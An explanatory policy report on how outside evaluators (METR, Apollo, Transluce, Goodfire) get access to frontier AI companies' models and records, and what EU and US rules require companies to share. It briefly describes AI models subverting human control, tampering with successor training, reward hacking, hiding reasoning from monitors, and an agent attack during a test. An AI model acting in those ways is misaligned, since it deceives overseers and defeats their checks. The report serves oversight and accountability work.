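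OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Evaluators make mistakes, and a company's staff are often the best people to spot them. But staff could point out mistakes in comments without the company having a right to refuse publication.

A company's right to block publication makes favourable reports less convincing. Suppose ten evaluators each examine a safety claim, and three find it wrong. If the companies block those three reports, readers see only seven confirmations, just as they would if only seven evaluations had taken place and all had gone well. Readers can't rule this out even if no company ever blocks a report.

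### Reporting under a right to block

OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss review, and METR made one material edit as a result. In a passage on how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria for "High" capability, METR's post had compared the published research paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. Readers know about the edit only because METR described it in a footnote. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions. Still, the request for criteria was the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed, and readers can't see how the draft differed from the final paper.

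In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that these staff would check for confidential information and trade secrets, not for unwelcome conclusions. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A company can easily honour an informal understanding when the findings are mostly reassuring, as they were here, but would find it much harder if an evaluator concluded that the company should not release its most valuable model.

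For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, but the companies did not approve the finished text. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals instead of before each release, so no launch date depended on its findings.

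### The case for working inside the company

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A misaligned model could start running without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't learn about by testing the model alone, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

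The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this argument. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the attack happened during a test, so an evaluator who received only a later, finished model would not have seen it. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR staff internal access in October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six work in the company's offices and can publish their findings without a company veto. They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

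The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms for redactions. Anthropic can require them only in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

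Architecture is the most troublesome of these categories, because METR's argument in the Frontier Risk Report that monitors can read a model's long reasoning depended on the model's architecture. If a company adopted a design that let a model do more of its reasoning where monitors couldn't read it, the public would have a strong interest in knowing, but the details would fall into a category that Anthropic can redact. METR could at least say that the redacted details mattered.

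METR published the first results of its deeper access on November 5, in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR's eleven weeks of work must have begun before that announcement, so older terms may have applied.

Under the terms, METR could publish its conclusions much more freely than its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could tell readers which findings depended on the redacted material. In its companion review, METR could also publicly disagree with the company about the early warning threshold.

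### Four pilots at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes what each will do.

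METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, transcripts from training and evaluations, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the monitors themselves.

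Goodfire studies the calculations inside models to learn why they behave as they do. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be valuable, but it is different from checking a safety claim on the public's behalf.

Apollo's and Transluce's terms are easier to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic, because all three specify what evaluators can say when the company withholds something.

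| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools roughly like those of the company's own risk assessors | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI or other evidence confirms it | How redactions or refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
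| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Trade secrets, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing".

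OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation turns substantive. METR had more freedom in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, when it could contact employees privately. An employee who thinks a manager has misled the evaluators is much less likely to speak up if the company has to be told first.

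OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. A pilot is a reasonable way to start, particularly for a company with little experience with outsiders in its systems, but a narrow one can support only limited conclusions.

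Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to defend when evaluators find that a model already in use is riskier than the company has said, because users would keep relying on the old claim in the meantime. A fixed deadline would at least stop the company from postponing publication indefinitely.

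### Transluce's terms

Of the pilots, Transluce's deals most directly with internal evaluation records. Its staff will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives early December 2026 as the planned start of the six-week pilot. The team will work at OpenAI's offices and can read the models' raw chains of thought, documents behind the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. It can also run some of its own tests on the models. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

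OpenAI must approve any staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

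The right to report refusals is valuable even if OpenAI never refuses anything. If the final report lists no declined requests, readers can infer that Transluce got what it asked for. Without that right, OpenAI could have turned down every request and the report would look the same. Listing refusals also lets readers judge them. Readers would probably accept that OpenAI should keep its model weights secret, but they might ask why it withheld the transcripts of a particular test.

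Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will have access to at least one of them.

The second restriction could hide the most important finding. Suppose Transluce plants ten cases of deception in transcripts from a released model, and OpenAI's tests catch nine. Transluce then does the same with an internal model, whose reasoning is harder to follow, and the tests catch only three. Transluce could publish only the first result. Readers would conclude that OpenAI's tests work well, even though the tests missed most cases on the kind of model Apollo considers most urgent to examine.

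Someone other than OpenAI's managers would still see the second result, because Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee may have more influence over OpenAI than a public report would, but nobody outside OpenAI and the foundation hears these appeals, and the public can't check how the committee responds.

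Transluce calls the pilot a first step and intends to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. In the meantime, Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can more easily compare one company's terms with another's.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

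Apollo Research is examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its working conditions, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the agreement.

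Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that one training task rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can publish this if it finds the task in the training records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

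This rule stops Apollo from publishing office rumours as fact, and if OpenAI refuses an attestation, readers at least learn that there is a gap. However, asking for an attestation shows OpenAI what Apollo has heard. Only a few people may have known it, so OpenAI might guess that the engineer was the source, and the engineer might prefer to say nothing.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company intended to give. He also objected to what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued.

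If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do most of the work it announced. Evidence from one part of one training run could show that OpenAI had encouraged subversion there, but not that it had avoided doing so elsewhere. It would also show very little about what models do when OpenAI's staff use them. Nightingale concluded in a memo that Apollo didn't have enough access to assess the claims it was supposed to. If Chen is right, the narrow access was only a starting point, and Apollo may still get more.

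EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's right to speak about its working conditions has therefore proved useful before it has published any findings. Under the 2025 contract terms, evaluators had to keep the access they had agreed to confidential.

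### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who was its technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies.

One disputed point is whether the three shared too much with outsiders. All of them deny going beyond their jobs. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still developing those policies, and that building trust with the investigators required close contact. Mikita Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, senior people at OpenAI supported this work,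 and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

The researchers also deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Jasmine Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive, but says this was an accident. Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes.

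OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality. If each employee decides which secrets an outsider may hear, the limits in an evaluation agreement have little effect, and companies will be less willing to give evaluators access. The letter is only one side's account, which isn't enough to determine whether the researchers broke a rule.

However, the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers became afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, employees have to guess whether answering an evaluator's question could get them fired, so it is safest for them to say as little as possible.

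The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give evaluators less access. The pilots announced in November were narrower than Altman had promised, but the dismissals may not have been the cause. OpenAI may have found the original promise harder to keep than it expected.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Even evaluators who are free to publish may have reasons to soften their criticism, including money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some, including Transluce, have declined. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still prefer to stay on good terms with the company.

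METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The access probably matters more, because METR could buy tokens elsewhere but can't get unreleased models from anyone else. Concern about future access has already affected some of the drafting of the Hugging Face report.

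Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators can't be fully independent operationally while they work in company offices, on company laptops, and with tools the company can switch off. They accept that dependence to see records they could not see otherwise. Publishing the terms of access helps readers judge whether the access was worth the dependence.

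Ownership and careers can also tie evaluators to companies. According to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but few auditors have received such an offer from a company they later assessed. People also move between evaluators and companies. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at UK AISI between two periods at OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator may hesitate to criticise a likely future employer. OpenAI's rules for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

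Evaluation teams are also small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI. A team of that size can investigate a few questions well but can't follow everything a large company does, so its choice of questions matters a lot. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

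The most basic limit is that evaluators have no authority over the company. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. METR works in a similar way, but a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings barely influence the company's decisions.

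### Should the evidence itself be public?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, questions whether verification is the right goal. Cotra thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for that. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. For example, a company may report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may simply have taught the model to do well on such tests.

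Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence instead of ruling on claims, and to publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but they could study the evidence and reach their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of having to accept the evaluators' judgement.

According to Cotra, this would have three benefits. Companies would learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which the industry needs before it can agree on standards. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help shape those standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is very hard if both publish only a verdict.

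Apollo has more confidence in checking claims. The claim in its pilot, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is quite precise, and one clear counterexample would refute it. But if Apollo finds no counterexample, readers can judge that result only if they know where it looked, how likely its search was to find one, and which records it never saw. That requires much of the evidence that Cotra wants evaluators to publish.

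The main obstacle is that details useful for safety can also help competitors. Sometimes the uses are easy to separate. A description of how a monitor missed a misbehaving agent would help other companies protect themselves without teaching them to train a stronger model. But METR's November assessment of Anthropic was about the speed of research, so much of the evidence for its conclusion also showed how Anthropic had become faster.

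Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything, because of redactions and limited time. Even the Hugging Face report, which Cotra considers fairly close to the ideal, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code used in the analysis. The prompts would have helped readers judge the work, since an OpenAI model did most of the reading.

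## What do laws and standards require companies to share?

Companies agreed voluntarily to all the reviews described so far. Several laws now require them to share some evidence about their most advanced models, mostly in summaries, though the EU's arrangements also include transcripts.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", such as helping people make weapons or escaping human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act another way. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's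 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A company that has signed the Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to include all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines. The required contents don't include confidence intervals, but the Code gives statistical significance as one example of how a company might show that its tests were sound.

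The company also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can be full transcripts, since the Code gives "trajectories", the step-by-step records of an agent's run, as an example. The Code doesn't specify whether the samples must include the chain of thought. If a run is important for understanding a risk, the company has to provide it too. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample later.

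The right to ask for more transcripts matters a lot. Suppose a company's test has 100 runs, and 10 contain a reward hack. A random sample of five transcripts would include none of the hacks 58 percent of the time, while a sample of 30 would include none only about 2 percent of the time. But the company draws the samples itself, and the Code doesn't require it to prove that the draw was fair, for example by publishing hashes of all its transcripts before the draw.

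The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A company can't otherwise black out a pathogen's name or a trade secret, but EU law requires the Office to protect confidential information. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company can send it up to 15 business days late if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company submits an interim report first. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to include the samples, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees a transcript.

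Companies have to share much less with the public. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### How the Commission can check

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and can fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

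The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can request as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the computers that run it. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are investigating. The regulation's examples of access don't include transcripts of the company's past tests, but evaluators with this much access could rerun the tests and produce their own transcripts.

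When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against organisations such as Apollo, whose relevant experience comes partly from working with the companies. The experts must also keep business secrets confidential, so they may be able to tell the Commission much more than they can tell the public.

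According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which an employee could use to report a test that the company left out of its Model Report. The samples alone would not reveal that omission.

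These records are useful only if the Office has enough qualified people to read them. In their 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruit technical experts much faster.

### What counts as "appropriate" access?

The Code also requires companies to have outside evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must not control their conclusions.

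Under the Code, these evaluators should get enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. They should also get information such as test sets and past evaluation results, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

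Charnock and colleagues turn these three standards into three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information about internal evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Queries, including to a helpful-only version, with the chain of thought | Assertions about the company's tests | At least 20 business days |
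| AL2 | State of the art | Also retraining, and the probability the model gives each possible token | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | More innovative | Also the model's internal calculations | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little systemic risk. AL2 might suit a model with much greater abilities than its predecessor. AL3 might suit such a model when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

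The Code seems to call for more than AL1. It lists past evaluation results among the information for evaluators, whereas AL1 provides only assertions about those results. Under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which would make AL2 the usual standard. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably interpret the Code in different ways.

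Even at AL2, an evaluator gets no transcripts of the company's own tests. On this reading, a company could send the AI Office five transcripts from every test, show none to its outside evaluators, and still comply with the Code.

The company has to describe in its Model Report what access outside evaluators received. If the evaluators found no problems but had only a few days and no helpful-only model, the AI Office will know to give that result less weight. The company also has to attach any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

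The Code bars a company from taking action against outsiders who study a model after its release and publish their findings, as long as they follow the company's disclosure procedure and other basic rules. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. By contrast, the OpenAI contracts published in 2025 required evaluators who tested models before release to get written approval to publish.

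### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company could meet the last requirement by stating that no outside evaluators took part.

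ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that a system card can serve as the transparency report. The law therefore makes publication compulsory but requires little that the leading companies weren't already publishing. Companies can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A draft from mid-2025 would have required annual outside audits of whether companies were following their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither California nor New York included an audit requirement in its final law.

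The first version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required companies to record their tests and results, "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing procedure. Companies would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. However, the rule did not itself give outsiders a right to see the records.

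New York seems to have dropped that rule. The final text from the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the article that contained it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new transparency reports as identical to California's, so large companies again have to provide only summaries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) adds that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new office in the state's financial services department make rules. That office may be able to ask for more detail later.

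Unlike the other two states' laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

Whether such auditors read transcripts will depend on what they have to check. A list of tests and dates may be enough to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but an auditor would have to read some of the transcripts to check whether the scores are right.

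### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

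Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to manage its own work, such as rules about who has to approve a release. An auditor could check that the right people approved a model without reading the transcripts behind their decision.

### Standards for evaluators and auditors

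AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard that Transluce plans to use, is voluntary and sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators need enough technical access to assess the characteristics in question. Where relevant, they should also get the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), information about its training, known vulnerabilities, and the results of the company's own evaluations. If customers can retrain the model on their own data, evaluators should be able to as well.

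A company could provide those results as a table of scores. An evaluator who wants transcripts would have to argue that they are relevant to the evaluation, and the company could disagree. STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, is also voluntary and covers methods and results but not full transcripts.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. They recommend the lowest, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, though an audit at that level mainly supports conclusions about a particular system.

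AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at this level see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Auditors would find it hard to reach AAL-2 for a claim about test results without transcripts, because they would have to accept the company's account of what happened in each run.

AAL-3 and AAL-4, which would rely even less on trust, are not yet feasible. Depending on the assurance level and the audit's scope, the evidence could include the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

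Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary would protect the details, but auditors would depend on an AI's judgement, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

They also propose that audit findings lapse automatically when key assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, a finding about one version of a model might lapse when the company releases another. The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see only a summary or redacted version.

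### Who would get the transcripts?

| Law or standard | Who sees the evidence | Does it include transcripts of internal evaluations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Yes, random samples from each relevant evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | Only at AL3, as Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The public | No, only summaries |
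| SB 315 | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Possibly, depending on what they have to check |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Possibly, but a check of internal controls may not need them |
| AEF-1 | Outside evaluators | Only if they are relevant to the evaluation |
| AI Assurance Levels | Auditors | Probably from AAL-2 upwards |

The AI Office is the only body discussed here that should receive transcripts routinely, and only from companies that have signed the Code. Because it gets them unredacted, it can check claims about biological weapons that companies would never let the public examine. But it can't pass the transcripts to METR or SecureBio for a second opinion unless the company agrees or the Commission appoints those organisations as its experts.
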